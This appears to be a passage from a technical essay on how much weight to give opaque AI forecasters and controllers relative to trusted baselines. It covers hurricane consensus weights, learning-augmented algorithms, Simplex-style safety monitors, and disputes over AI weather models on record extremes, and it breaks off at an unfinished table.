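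Official guidance still favours the human forecast. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated in June 2026, describes the official forecast as having smaller errors on average than any individual model. This was not true of track forecasts at most ranges in 2025. Hogsett, who later founded HurriLab, makes a similar claim in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. He argues more convincingly that the physics models are worth keeping because they make different types of errors from AI models. Whether they still deserve weight depends on how correlated the two sets of errors are, and he gives no figures for that.

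In June 2026, the center's simple track consensus was a plain average of up to six models, including DeepMind, so w was 1/6 when all six were available. A rough calculation suggests that this is far too low. In 2025, before DeepMind joined, the Atlantic version of this consensus missed by 98.8 miles at three days, compared with DeepMind's 66.5. If those distances behaved like standard deviations, the best w would be 0.69 if the errors were uncorrelated and 1 if their correlation were 0.67. For correlations between 0 and 0.67, a weight of 1/6 gives an error of 83 to 90 miles, at least a quarter larger than DeepMind's alone.

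The corrected consensus could in principle learn a better weight, but DeepMind was not among its eleven listed inputs in June. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from a research institute at Colorado State University that works with the center, says work to add DeepMind was under way in April. One difficulty is that the model keeps changing. Google was running an experimental successor by September, and nobody can be sure how much of the old version's record applies to the new one.

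### When pretrained forecasters pay off

The hurricane record covers only one problem, with unusually careful scoring. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) compared opaque and classical forecasters on 30 datasets, including hospital admissions, electricity use and exchange rates. The opaque models were six neural networks already trained on large collections of other time series, so they could forecast a new series without further training. The classical methods were repeating the last seasonal cycle, exponential smoothing, ARIMA (a standard statistical model of how a series depends on its own past) and boosted trees. The researchers trained the classical methods on between 2% and 100% of each dataset's training data.

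| Result | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Best pretrained model ahead at every training size tested | 16 |
| Classical method ahead with 5% of the data or less | 6 |
| Classical method ahead only with 20% of the data or more | 8 |

On two of the last eight datasets, the pretrained model regained the lead when the classical methods had all the data. On three of the sixteen, its lead with full data was under 5%, small enough that it might not hold. Pretrained models were therefore the better choice on most datasets, but always using them would have meant choosing the worse method on about two in five.

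Jerome and Simon then tried to predict which group a dataset would fall into from four features that are quick to calculate: its length, the strength of its seasonal pattern, its noisiness and how closely nearby values resemble each other. Their predictions were right for 40% of datasets, less than the 53% they would have achieved by always guessing the largest group. They did find one useful rule, which is to use the pretrained model when a seasonal series has fewer than 700 training observations and only a small part of its history is available. However, the rule is based on ten datasets, and on six of them the classical methods had too little data to run. Further training on the new series rarely helped, and on short series it increased errors by up to 52%.

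The test is less decisive than 30 datasets might suggest. The researchers scored each model on at most five stretches of each series, then used those same scores to pick the best of six pretrained models and the best of four classical methods. A forecaster has to choose before seeing the scores, and having more candidates slightly favours the pretrained side. The datasets are also public, so some may have been in the pretrained models' training data. The researchers didn't test blends, so a classical method that lost might still have deserved some weight.

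Someone who wants to rely on the more accurate model needs a trial to find out which one it is. Jerome and Simon recommend a short pilot on 5% to 10% of the data when their rule doesn't apply. But some of the classical methods pulled ahead only with 20% of the data or more, so the model that does best in a pilot can later fall behind.

### Splitting the forecast by scale

Different models can be more accurate for different parts of a forecast. AI weather models are better at predicting large patterns, such as the winds that steer storms, while physics models run at finer resolution and represent small features more realistically. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the European weather centre that takes the large patterns from an AI model and the small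 features from a physics model.

The AI model first produces a complete 15-day forecast. The physics model then makes its own forecast in steps of seven and a half minutes, and at each step the system pulls its large-scale temperature and rotating winds toward the AI forecast:

change in X = change from the physics − (X in the physics model − X in the AI forecast)/τ

Here τ is 12 hours, so if nothing else changed, the gap between the models would shrink to 37% of its original size after 12 hours and 14% after a day. The pull applies only to patterns wider than about 2,000 km, and the physics model computes everything smaller. NOAA's hybrid, by contrast, averages complete forecasts.

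The researchers also weakened or removed the pull where the AI model had not proved more accurate. The pull builds up gradually over the first 12 hours, because the physics model does better alone at the very start, and it stops at the top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere, because AI models are not consistently better above that. Extending it to smaller patterns in a lower-resolution version improved scores by only 1% to 2% at first and then not at all.

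The researchers ran the hybrid from October 2025 to May 2026, making 50 forecasts each day. Compared with the physics model alone, it extended useful forecasts by up to two days in the tropics and about half a day elsewhere. It also improved forecasts of tropical storms' tracks without making forecasts of their strength worse. For temperature and wind near the surface, the improvement was up to 15% measured against the centre's own reconstruction of the weather, but typically 1% to 3% against weather stations. The difference may be partly because the AI model had trained on such reconstructions. Readings from a single station are also noisier and harder for any model to match.

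The design keeps the detail that forecasters trust in the physics model, but the physics model loses most of its independence from the AI model on large scales. If the AI forecast misplaces a steering wind, the system pulls the physics model toward the same mistake. Forecasters who want a check on the AI model would still need to run the physics model separately.

### A simple rule inside a complex model

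Stock returns are a harder test of judging by results, because so little of their variation is predictable. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou predicted the monthly return of the American stock market from 15 economic and financial variables. They turned these into as many as 12,000 random nonlinear combinations and fitted a regression to 12 months of data at a time. The profits from trading on the forecasts rose with the number of combinations, even though most statisticians would expect a model that can fit any 12 numbers perfectly to predict badly. The paper also gives a theory of why larger models should do better if the analyst shrinks their coefficients enough.

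Stefan Nagel replied in 2025 that the complex model was following a simple rule. With thousands of features and 12 months of data, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the last 12 returns, with the most weight on months when the variables were most like today's. Variables such as interest rates change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent. The model therefore predicts a rise when the market has risen lately, which is momentum trading, and it makes smaller bets when the variables are volatile. To show that the model had not learned this from the data, Nagel gave it artificial returns that tended to reverse. It still traded on momentum and lost money.

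The profits were real in the historical data, so someone who judges models by results could accept Nagel's account and keep trading. But the account changes what the record is evidence for. If the model had discovered patterns in 15 variables, it might adapt when those patterns changed. If it always follows momentum, it will make money only while momentum is profitable, and an investor could follow the same rule without the 12,000 features. An encompassing test would reveal this only if someone thought to include momentum as the baseline. The test would also need a long record. A forecast that explains 1% of the variation in monthly returns needs about 270 months, or more than 22 years, to have an even chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level against a forecast of no change.

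Kelly and Malamud have defended their theory. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, works out when random-feature models can beat a forecast of zero. Whether they can depends on how strong the signal is relative to the noise, and on the penalty that shrinks the model's coefficients. Below a certain penalty, the model does worse than a forecast of zero however strong the signal is. With enough shrinkage it can do better, unless the signal is spread evenly over all the features. A weaker signal requires more shrinkage. If the relation between the variables and returns drifts, the model needs a stronger signal to beat the zero forecast. If the signal is also weaker in use than in training, adding features increases the damage.

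Laguerre then used the theory to set a minimum penalty for forecasts of the American market. Portfolios built on those forecasts did substantially better than betting that recent moves would reverse, which Laguerre treats as equivalent to forecasting zero. This supports complex models only if the analyst pulls them firmly toward a simple forecast, much as the sceptic's prior pulls w toward zero. The comparison also doesn't answer Nagel, since a model that follows momentum without anyone noticing could beat a reversal strategy whenever momentum was profitable.

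## The case for limiting how much harm the opaque model can do

Someone who cannot tell how often an opaque model will fail can still limit how much damage a failure can do. On this view, the forecaster or engineer decides the worst loss they can accept and gives the opaque model as much influence as that limit allows. They don't need to estimate the model's reliability, and the limit still holds when a developer replaces the model with a new version that has no track record.

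A forecaster can limit the harm an opaque model does by capping how far it can move the forecast from the baseline. Suppose the forecaster blends the two models with a weight of w = 0.8 on the opaque one, but never lets the result move more than 2 away from the baseline. The forecast can then miss by at most 2 more than the baseline does, whatever the opaque model predicts. A low fixed weight alone doesn't provide this limit. If the baseline predicts 60 and a malfunctioning opaque model predicts 5,000, a weight of w = 0.1 still moves the forecast to 554.

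The table shows how different caps affect the error in the running example, where the baseline's typical error is 2 and the opaque model's is 1. The last column gives the squared error if the opaque model fails and its typical error rises to 10. The calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed and unrelated.

| Largest move from the baseline | Squared error, opaque model working | Squared error, opaque model failing |
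|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline only) | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 13.5 |
| No cap | 0.80 | 64.2 |

A cap of 2 raises the error by 0.37 in ordinary conditions and removes about nine-tenths of the error in a failure. It lowers the average error if the opaque model fails more than about once in 160 forecasts. A forecaster who has no idea of the failure rate can't use that threshold, but can still see how much error each cap adds in ordinary conditions and how much it removes in a failure.

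### Consistency and robustness

Computer scientists study the same trade-off in learning-augmented algorithms, which use predictions from machine learning but come with a guarantee in case the predictions are bad. They compare the cost of a decision rule with the optimum, meaning the cost to someone who knew the future. Two numbers describe a rule:

- Consistency is the largest possible ratio of cost to optimum when the prediction is correct.
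- Robustness is the largest possible ratio when the prediction may be anything at all.

Lower is better for both, and 1 is perfect.

The standard example is ski rental. Renting skis costs $1 a day and buying them costs $100. The skier doesn't know how long the season will last. With no forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. In the worst case the season ends that day, and the skier has spent $199, about twice the $100 that renting throughout would have cost.

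*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, first presented in 2018) added a forecast of the season's length. The skier chooses a number λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is for 100 days or more, the skier buys on day 100λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ. The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum if it is wrong. A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast.

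| λ | Purchase day, long season forecast | Purchase day, short season forecast | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

With λ = 0.5 and a forecast of a long season, the skier rents for 49 days and then buys, spending $149. If the season is long, that is about 1.5 times the optimum of $100. If it ends on day 50, the optimum is $50 and the ratio is about 3. A skier who can accept a ratio of at most 5 would choose λ = 1/(5 − 1) = 0.25, however good the forecast is. In 2020 Alexander Wei and Fred Zhang proved that, when the purchase price is large, no deterministic rule can improve one of these two ratios without worsening the other.

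The result depends on measuring loss as a ratio. After a forecast of a long season, a skier who buys on day 10 can pay $109 when $10 would have been enough, about 11 times the optimum. One who buys on day 50 can pay $149 when $50 would have been enough, about 3 times the optimum. The overspend is $99 in both cases, so someone who cares about dollars lost can't limit the worst loss by waiting until day 50. The choice of λ changes the worst loss in dollars only after a forecast of a short season, when the skier can waste $199 with λ = 0.5 and $999 with λ = 0.1.

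Robustness also covers the worst possible forecast, which may be very different from the one the skier received. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, call this overly conservative and design rules that make the best trade-off for each forecast separately. If the forecast is for 60 days and λ = 0.5, the standard rule delays buying until day 200. Buying on day 100 instead reduces the worst ratio from 3 to 2, and it costs nothing extra if the forecast is right, because the season would already be over.

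Buying earlier has a drawback when the forecast is slightly wrong. If the forecast is for 99 days and the season lasts 100, a skier who buys on day 100 spends $199, while one who planned to wait until day 200 spends $100. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, analyse a range of purchase days between these two. All of them have the same consistency and robustness over the full set of forecasts, but they differ in how quickly small forecast errors raise the cost. Consistency and robustness alone therefore do not determine which rule is best.

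### When a small error costs as much as a large one

A rule is smooth if its cost rises gradually with the forecast error. The standard ski-rental rule with λ = 0.5 is smooth. If the forecast is for 100 days and the season lasts 90, its ratio rises only from 1.5 to 1.66. A rule is brittle if even a tiny error can raise the ratio from its consistency to its robustness.

Benomar and Perchet show this with a search problem in which someone has lost their keys on a long straight road and doesn't know in which direction. The best fixed plan is to walk a short way in one direction, return, walk twice as far in the other direction, and keep doubling, which takes at most 9 times the direct distance. If the searcher has a forecast of where the keys are, they can choose the turning points so that one falls exactly on the forecast location. They then walk at most 3 times the direct distance if the forecast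 is right (the plan's consistency) and at most 9 times however wrong it is (its robustness), so the forecast appears to carry no risk.

Suppose the forecast location is 100 metres east. If the keys are there, the searcher walks about 200 metres on the earlier, shorter trips and then 100 metres east to find them, about 300 metres in total. If the keys are 101 metres east, the searcher turns round one metre short of them, walks back, goes 200 metres west, returns, and reaches them after about 901 metres in total. The 1% error triples the distance, and the forecast is almost no help.

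Aiming 10% past the forecast location would fix this case, but it would raise the ratio for a perfect forecast to 3.2, and the same loss would occur if the keys were just over 110 metres away. Benomar and Perchet instead make the overshoot random, so that no particular error is certain to cause that loss. With an average overshoot of 10%, the expected ratio is at most 3.2 for a perfect forecast and 4.4 when the forecast is 1% short, and the worst case is still 9.

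In some problems every optimal rule is brittle, meaning that a slight error in the forecast can make it perform as badly as its robustness allows. Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, in *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2024), prove this for a trader who must convert dollars into euros as the exchange rate moves, with a forecast of the highest rate it will reach. They call a rule optimal if no other rule with the same robustness has better consistency. If rates can range from 1 to 100, a trader with no forecast can guarantee a ratio of about 3.6. One who accepts a robustness of 5 in order to profit from a forecast is guaranteed only 5 unless the forecast is exactly right, which is worse than the guarantee without a forecast.

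Elenter and colleagues propose letting the trader specify a profile, which sets the worst acceptable ratio for each range of the actual highest rate. An algorithm then checks whether any trading rule can meet the profile and produces one if so. The trader can demand more protection if the market falls short of the forecast than if it exceeds it.

Brittleness can be avoided in some of these problems. Benomar and Perchet studied a related task in which the trader must sell everything at a single price, and found that an optimal rule for it was brittle. They used randomness to smooth the rule, which made it somewhat less consistent and less robust. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) then showed that optimal rules for this task do not need randomness. Li, Christianson and Li report that these newer rules also degrade gradually. Forecasts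 are almost never exact, so before relying on a robustness guarantee, an engineer should calculate how much performance the rule loses when the opaque model is off by its usual error.

### The price of protection in longer problems

The skier makes one purchase, but many systems make thousands of linked decisions. A data centre, for example, pays to run servers and also pays each time it switches them on or off. Computer scientists call this a metrical task system. *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems* (Christianson, Shen and Wierman, 2023) gives an algorithm whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the cost of following the opaque model's advice. Its cost is also at most 2^(c/ε) times that of a trusted baseline, where c is a constant. Halving ε therefore squares the worst-case factor, turning 10 into 100. Christianson and colleagues prove that,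 in general, no algorithm can avoid a trade-off this steep.

Protecting against a bad model sacrifices far less performance in caching. A cache is a small, fast memory with room for k pages of data. When a program requests a page that isn't there, the computer must fetch it and, if the cache is full, remove another. The best page to remove is the one the program won't need again for the longest time, so a model that predicts when each page will next be requested can be very useful. But if the model is wrong, the ratio of fetches made by following it blindly to the fewest possible has no upper limit.

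*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to September 2026, describes a method called Guard that avoids this. Guard protects some pages from removal after the model makes mistakes. For several existing prediction methods, it keeps a consistency of 1, so no performance is lost when the predictions are perfect. With room for 100 pages, its robustness is about 12.4, compared with about 5.2 for the best randomized method that uses no predictions. The proof relies on specific features of caching, so engineers can't apply it elsewhere.

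*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general recipe. For each decision, the computer follows the opaque model with probability w and the baseline algorithm otherwise. For a cache with 100 pages and w = 0.5, the recipe has a consistency of 4 and a robustness of about 21. Those figures are worse than Guard's, but engineers can apply the recipe to almost any baseline algorithm. Each problem still needs its own proof of how well the recipe works.

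The guarantee of Dallot and colleagues also holds over every stretch of the sequence. An engineer can therefore have a separate program estimate the model's current reliability and adjust w, while the guarantee limits the damage for whatever w is in use. Dallot and colleagues assume that bad advice arrives independently at random, though each piece can be as harmful as possible. They concede that their approach suits long sequences better than single decisions such as ski rental.

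Choosing at random between the two methods does not always limit harm. Zhao and colleagues consider tossing a coin once at the start to decide which method to follow throughout. If following the opaque model can do unlimited harm, the average harm under this plan is also unlimited, however small w is. The caching recipe avoids this problem because the computer chooses at random again for each decision, so the baseline algorithm has repeated chances to repair the damage.

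### Controllers that engineers cannot safely average

In engineering control, each action changes the situation that the next action must handle. A thermostat, an autopilot and a battery charger all measure the state of a system and act to move it toward a target. The usual trusted baseline is a linear controller, which multiplies each deviation from the target by a fixed number. A controller is stabilising if the deviations shrink to zero over time.

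Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, begin with a system whose response to actions is linear and fully known. Outside disturbances push it around, and an opaque model forecasts them. One controller acts as if every forecast is right, and the baseline ignores the forecasts. The proposed controller takes w times the first action plus 1 − w times the second. Leaving out constants, its cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction of at most about

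w²ε + (1 − w)²

where ε measures how far the forecasts' errors would push the actions off course. The best weight is 1/(1 + ε), which is Bates and Granger's weight for unrelated errors with variances of 1 and ε. At that weight the excess is ε/(1 + ε). It stays below 1 however bad the forecasts are, whereas a controller that trusts them fully has an excess of ε.

The engineer doesn't know ε in advance, so the researchers also designed a version that adjusts w using the disturbances observed so far. Its cost stays within a fixed multiple of the optimum whatever the forecast error, though the bound gets looser if the disturbances or forecasts vary a lot. In simulations of a robot following a path and of a charging station with a battery, it did almost as well as the best fixed weight chosen in hindsight. The researchers also examined a simpler method that uses the forecasts until their total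 error passes a threshold, then stops using them. It is consistent and robust, but it performs well only when the forecasts are nearly perfect or very poor.

Averaging is much more dangerous when the opaque model chooses actions instead of forecasting disturbances. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a weighted average of two stabilising controllers can be unstable. The theorem covers systems with at least two quantities to control, where the controller can push each one independently. For any weight strictly between 0 and 1 and almost any linear controller, there is a stabilising controller that makes the average of the two unstable.

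A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a system has two deviations, p and q, both starting at 1.

| Controller | Next p | Next q | Deviations over time (p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4q | 0 | (1, 1), (4, 0), (0, 0) |
| Second | 0 | 4p | (1, 1), (0, 4), (0, 0) |
| Equal average | 2q | 2p | (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4), (8, 8) |

Each controller removes both deviations within two steps by eliminating one while temporarily making the other worse. The average of the two controllers eliminates neither, so p and q amplify each other and both double at every step. After ten steps they are 1,024 times their original size. In this example, every weight between about 0.07 and 0.93 makes the system unstable.

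This can't happen when a forecaster averages two temperature predictions, because the average is never further from the truth than the worse prediction. Switching controllers at every step doesn't solve the problem either. Starting with the first controller gives (4, 0), then (0, 16), then (64, 0).

The 2022 paper's remedy is to give the opaque controller a weight, w, that starts at 1 and can only fall. At each step, the system calculates from recent behaviour how much weight the opaque controller should get. It then lowers w to that level or to its previous value minus a fixed amount, whichever is lower. If the system reaches its target, w stops falling. Otherwise, w reaches 0 and the baseline takes over permanently, so endless mixing or alternation between the two controllers can't keep the system unstable.

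Li and colleagues prove that this controller eventually brings the deviations to zero even if the opaque controller is poor. But their bound allows the deviations to grow while the opaque controller's weight, w, is still above 0, and they can grow more if that controller is worse or w falls slowly. An aircraft that dives steeply before returning to level flight would meet this definition of stability. Because w never rises, an opaque controller that fails briefly and then recovers doesn't regain its influence.

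The researchers tested the method on two problems. One was cart-pole, a simulation in which a controller moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. They used four neural networks that other researchers had trained, and a linear baseline whose values for mass and length were off by about 50%. When the pole started almost upright, the networks did better than the baseline. When it started at a larger angle, the baseline did better, and two of the networks failed to stabilise the pole. The combined controller stabilised it in those cases too.

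The second test used records of electric-vehicle charging. The researchers trained a network on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic and tested it on days before and after people began working from home. Before the change, the combined controller matched the network. Afterwards, it earned an average total reward of 1,951, 27% more than the 1,540 the network earned alone. This shows that the baseline limited the damage from a real change in conditions, but the researchers didn't test the baseline on its own, so we can't tell whether keeping the network was worthwhile after the change.

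### Simplex: letting the opaque controller act until the last safe moment

Engineers can avoid averaging by giving one controller full command at a time. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but complex controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches command between them. Before the system runs, engineers work out its recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring it back safely. The complex controller operates freely inside that region. If the state comes close to the edge, the monitor switches command to the simple controller.

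One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software has a secondary controller based on the older control laws of the Boeing 747.

In one example, a driverless train is approaching a barrier. The simple controller applies the brakes, which slow the train by 2 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, the train needs v²/4 metres to stop, so at 10 metres per second it needs 25 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second. Between checks, the opaque controller could at worst accelerate the train to 10.2 metres per second while covering about 1 metre. The train would then need about 26 metres to stop, so at 10 metres per second the monitor must apply the brakes once the barrier is less than about 27 metres away.

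The only information this calculation needs about the opaque controller is the most it could physically do in a tenth of a second. The opaque controller's weight, w, is 1 well inside the recovery region and 0 at its edge. Unlike a gate based on the type of case, which depends on which model usually does better on such cases, the Simplex monitor checks only whether the baseline could still rescue the system.

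Simplex gives the opaque controller much more freedom than an average would, and can return command to it after the simple controller has restored a safe state. To prevent the two controllers from alternating harmfully, engineers can keep the simple one in command until the state is well inside the region. But Simplex protects only against leaving the region. An opaque controller can waste fuel or give passengers an uncomfortable ride indefinitely, because neither puts the train in danger of hitting the barrier.

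A monitor also needs time to react. It can stop a train safely because the train moves continuously and the brakes still work at the edge of the safe region. An insurer that has sold a ten-year policy at far too low a price has no comparable way to recover. For irreversible decisions, the limit has to apply before the opaque model's output takes effect, as a cap on the forecast does.

### Staking a small share on the opaque model

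For repeated predictions, a forecaster can limit the total harm without choosing a cap. The method is (A,B)-Prod, from Sani, Neu and Lazaric's 2014 paper *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*. It assumes that the loss on each prediction lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on earlier choices.

The forecaster gives each model a score. The baseline's score stays at 1 − η, where η is a small number. The opaque model's score starts at η, and after each prediction the forecaster multiplies it by

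1 + η × (baseline's loss − opaque model's loss)

The weight w is the opaque model's share of the two scores combined. The opaque model's score compounds if it keeps winning, which moves w toward 1, and shrinks toward zero if it keeps losing.

The fixed score is what protects the baseline. The logarithm of the combined score rises by at most η times the amount by which the blend beats the baseline, and falls by at least η times any shortfall. But the combined score can never drop below the baseline's 1 − η. So the blend's total loss can exceed the baseline's by at most

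ln(1/(1 − η))/η

which is between 1 and 1.4 for any η up to 0.5. The forecaster can lose roughly as much as one completely wrong prediction would cost, over any number of predictions and however badly the opaque model behaves.

For 10,000 predictions, a suitable η is about 0.015. The blend's total loss is then at most about 1 more than the baseline's and about 430 more than the opaque model's. If the opaque model is better, starting so cautiously may therefore add as much as 0.043 to the forecaster's average loss per prediction. If the opaque model's loss were 0.1 lower than the baseline's on every prediction, w would take about 2,750 predictions to reach 0.5. A forecaster who estimated the weight from the record would reach 0.5 far sooner.

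Sani and colleagues instead gave the fixed score to an opportunistic method that does well when the data are easy, and the changing score to a cautious method designed for the worst case. The strong protection covers whichever model has the fixed score, so a forecaster who wants to protect a trusted baseline must give the baseline that score.

*Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) contrasts this kind of reversible adjustment with methods that switch permanently to a safe algorithm once the evidence turns against the risky one. With (A,B)-Prod, an opaque model that has failed can regain its weight by performing well, which isn't possible in Li and colleagues' controller, where the weight only falls. But the guarantee covers only the total loss. An opaque model that has saved 300 over several years and then fails can lose nearly all of it before its weight falls, and the blend will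 still meet the guarantee of doing about as well as the baseline.

### A baseline whose guarantee still holds

All these methods transfer risk from the opaque model to the baseline. If the baseline forecast is bad, a forecast that must stay within 2 of it can be bad too. (A,B)-Prod limits loss relative to the baseline, so if the baseline's loss triples after a regime shift, the limit on total loss rises as well. These guarantees are weaker than the one in ski rental, which depends only on prices the skier knows.

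Li and colleagues' guarantee for nonlinear systems also has two conditions. The linear controller must stabilise the part of the system that engineers have modelled, and the unmodelled part must be small enough for that controller to handle. The cart-pole test suggests some tolerance, since a 50% error in mass and length did no obvious harm. But an engineer who doesn't know how large the unmodelled part is can't check the second condition, so the proof offers little more assurance than the opaque controller's record does.

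A baseline protects best when it doesn't depend on conditions that may change. The network had learned when drivers plugged in their cars, and working from home changed those habits. The baseline relied on a rough model of the charging system, which presumably changed much less. If engineers had built the baseline from the same pre-pandemic charging records, it might have failed too.

Zhao and colleagues warn that adding a monitor or running a baseline alongside the opaque model does not by itself create a guarantee, so a fallback needs its own proof. They add that a monitor can act only on signals it receives in time. With the two-year loans that Hand studied, for example, a monitor that waited to see who repaid would have acted too late. Most of the theory sets the level of trust before the prediction error is known, and a rule that adjusts trust later needs both an observable sign of error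 and a separate proof.

Engineers can allow for doubts about the baseline only by restricting the opaque model further. If rain reduces the train's braking from 2 to 1.5 metres per second per second, a train that starts braking at the 27-metre limit can hit the barrier at about 5 metres per second. Moving the limit out to about 36 metres prevents the crash, but unless the monitor can detect rain, the train must also brake early on every dry day.

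## Does the opaque model fail first when conditions change?

A forecaster who lowers w whenever conditions look unfamiliar expects the opaque model to lose more accuracy than the baseline. In the running example, the best w is 0.8 if the errors are unrelated. If a change triples the opaque model's error and doesn't affect the baseline's, the best w falls to 0.31. If the change triples both errors, the best w stays at 0.8, although the forecasts are much worse.

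The usual reason to expect the opaque model to lose more accuracy is that it learned its patterns from a sample, and those patterns may not hold outside it. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, the Geneva statistician Sebastian Engelke describes AI weather models as "relatively constrained to the range" of their training data. The equations in a physics model apply at 45°C just as they do at 25°C, even where nobody has recorded 45°C before.

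But baselines also rest on assumptions that can stop being true. A physics model approximates what happens close to the ground, and meteorologists know that it handles calm nights poorly. A statistical baseline may assume that the seasonal pattern never changes. An opaque model may also have more relevant training data than the local record suggests. A temperature of 40°C is extraordinary in London but not in Seville, and a model trained on the whole world has data from both. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, reports that AI models can learn about such events from other regions.

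### The dispute over record-breaking weather

The most direct evidence that opaque models fail first comes from *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (*Science Advances*, April 2026). Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics model, on later weather that broke the heat, cold or wind records set at each place between 1979 and 2017. The AI models did well on ordinary weather but forecast too few records and underestimated the margins by which records were broken. Their errors grew with those margins.

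Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented conditions. In a press release from Zhang's current institute in Karlsruhe (KIT, 2026), Engelke says that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". Earlier studies of single events had produced inconsistent results. Zhang and colleagues note in slides on the paper that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that summer's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

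All three AI models are deterministic, meaning they give one number for each place and time. Two papers from October 2026 argue that this explains much of the result, rather than any inability to extrapolate: Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, *Beyond the record*. Their argument concerns both what the models forecast and which cases the researchers scored.

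A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39°C. If the local record is 40°C, the model will not forecast a record, even though there is a 50% chance of one. HRES instead simulates a single possible future, so it can forecast 42°C, but it will sometimes do so when the outcome is 36°C.

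The second part concerns selection on extreme outcomes. Suppose a place's temperature differs from normal by the sum of two normally distributed parts, a predictable one with a variance of 16 and an unpredictable one with a variance of 4. The ideal forecast of the average is the predictable part. On days that turn out 10°C above normal, the predictable part averages only 8°C, because the unpredictable part is usually positive too. The ideal forecast is therefore 2°C too low on average on those days, and 3°C too low on days that turn out 15°C above normal. Even an ideal forecast of the average would show errors that grow with the size of the extreme, like those Zhang and colleagues found.

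The table compares this ideal forecast with two others. One exaggerates every departure from normal by a quarter. The other is a single random run of a perfect physics model, which adds its own unpredictable variation.

| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Squared error, days 10°C above normal | Share of days forecast at least 10°C above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal average | 4 | 7.2 | 0.6% |
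| Exaggerated average | 5 | 5.0 | 2.3% |
| Single random run | 8 | 11.2 | 1.3% |

The true share of hot days is 1.3%. The exaggerated forecast predicts far too many hot days and is worse overall than the ideal average, but it has the lowest error on the days that turned out hot. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because scoring only the cases that turned out extreme rewards whoever predicts extremes most often.

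The single run forecasts extremes as often as they happen, while the average forecasts them only half as often, so averaging can explain why the AI models forecast too few records. It doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on those records, because a random run of a perfect model would have larger errors than the average. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of the European centre's physics ensemble in more than 80% of record cases. They attribute this to HRES being a single run, but a random run from a perfect ensemble would be above the average only half the time, even on record days. HRES therefore probably had some other advantage, such as its finer resolution or a tendency to run warmer that happened to suit those days.

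### Whether the models had the information

A forecast that is always 2°C too low on the hottest days is poor if people take it literally, but it may still contain all the information needed to predict records, since anyone who knows about the error can correct it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the same three AI models and HRES, using about 20 million forecasts from 2020 for each variable and forecast range.

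One study converted each single-number forecast into probabilities for the possible outcomes, based on what had happened after similar forecasts from the same model. It assumed only that a higher forecast never makes high outcomes less likely. The probabilities were scored on extreme values, including on days when nothing extreme happened, so that false alarms counted. GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, and the ranking of the models hardly changed between moderate extremes and records.

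This is good evidence that the AI models' low forecasts of extremes were mostly a matter of scale. It doesn't show that a forecaster could have achieved these scores, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same cases they scored it on. They did this for every model, so the comparison is fair, but all the scores are too good. Someone who used GraphCast's uncorrected forecasts to warn of record heat would still have issued too few warnings.

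### Heat records in 2022

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem of single-number forecasts by testing three ensembles. Two came from AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast), which produce many possible forecasts instead of an average. The third was the European centre's physics ensemble. Forecasters usually correct such an ensemble before using it, so the researchers also tested a version whose average and spread they had adjusted at each location using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

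The test covered forecasts of land temperature in 2022, made up to five days ahead, against records from 1979 to 2017. The first column covers all forecast ranges, and the other two cover forecasts made three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Observed records for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score over raw physics |
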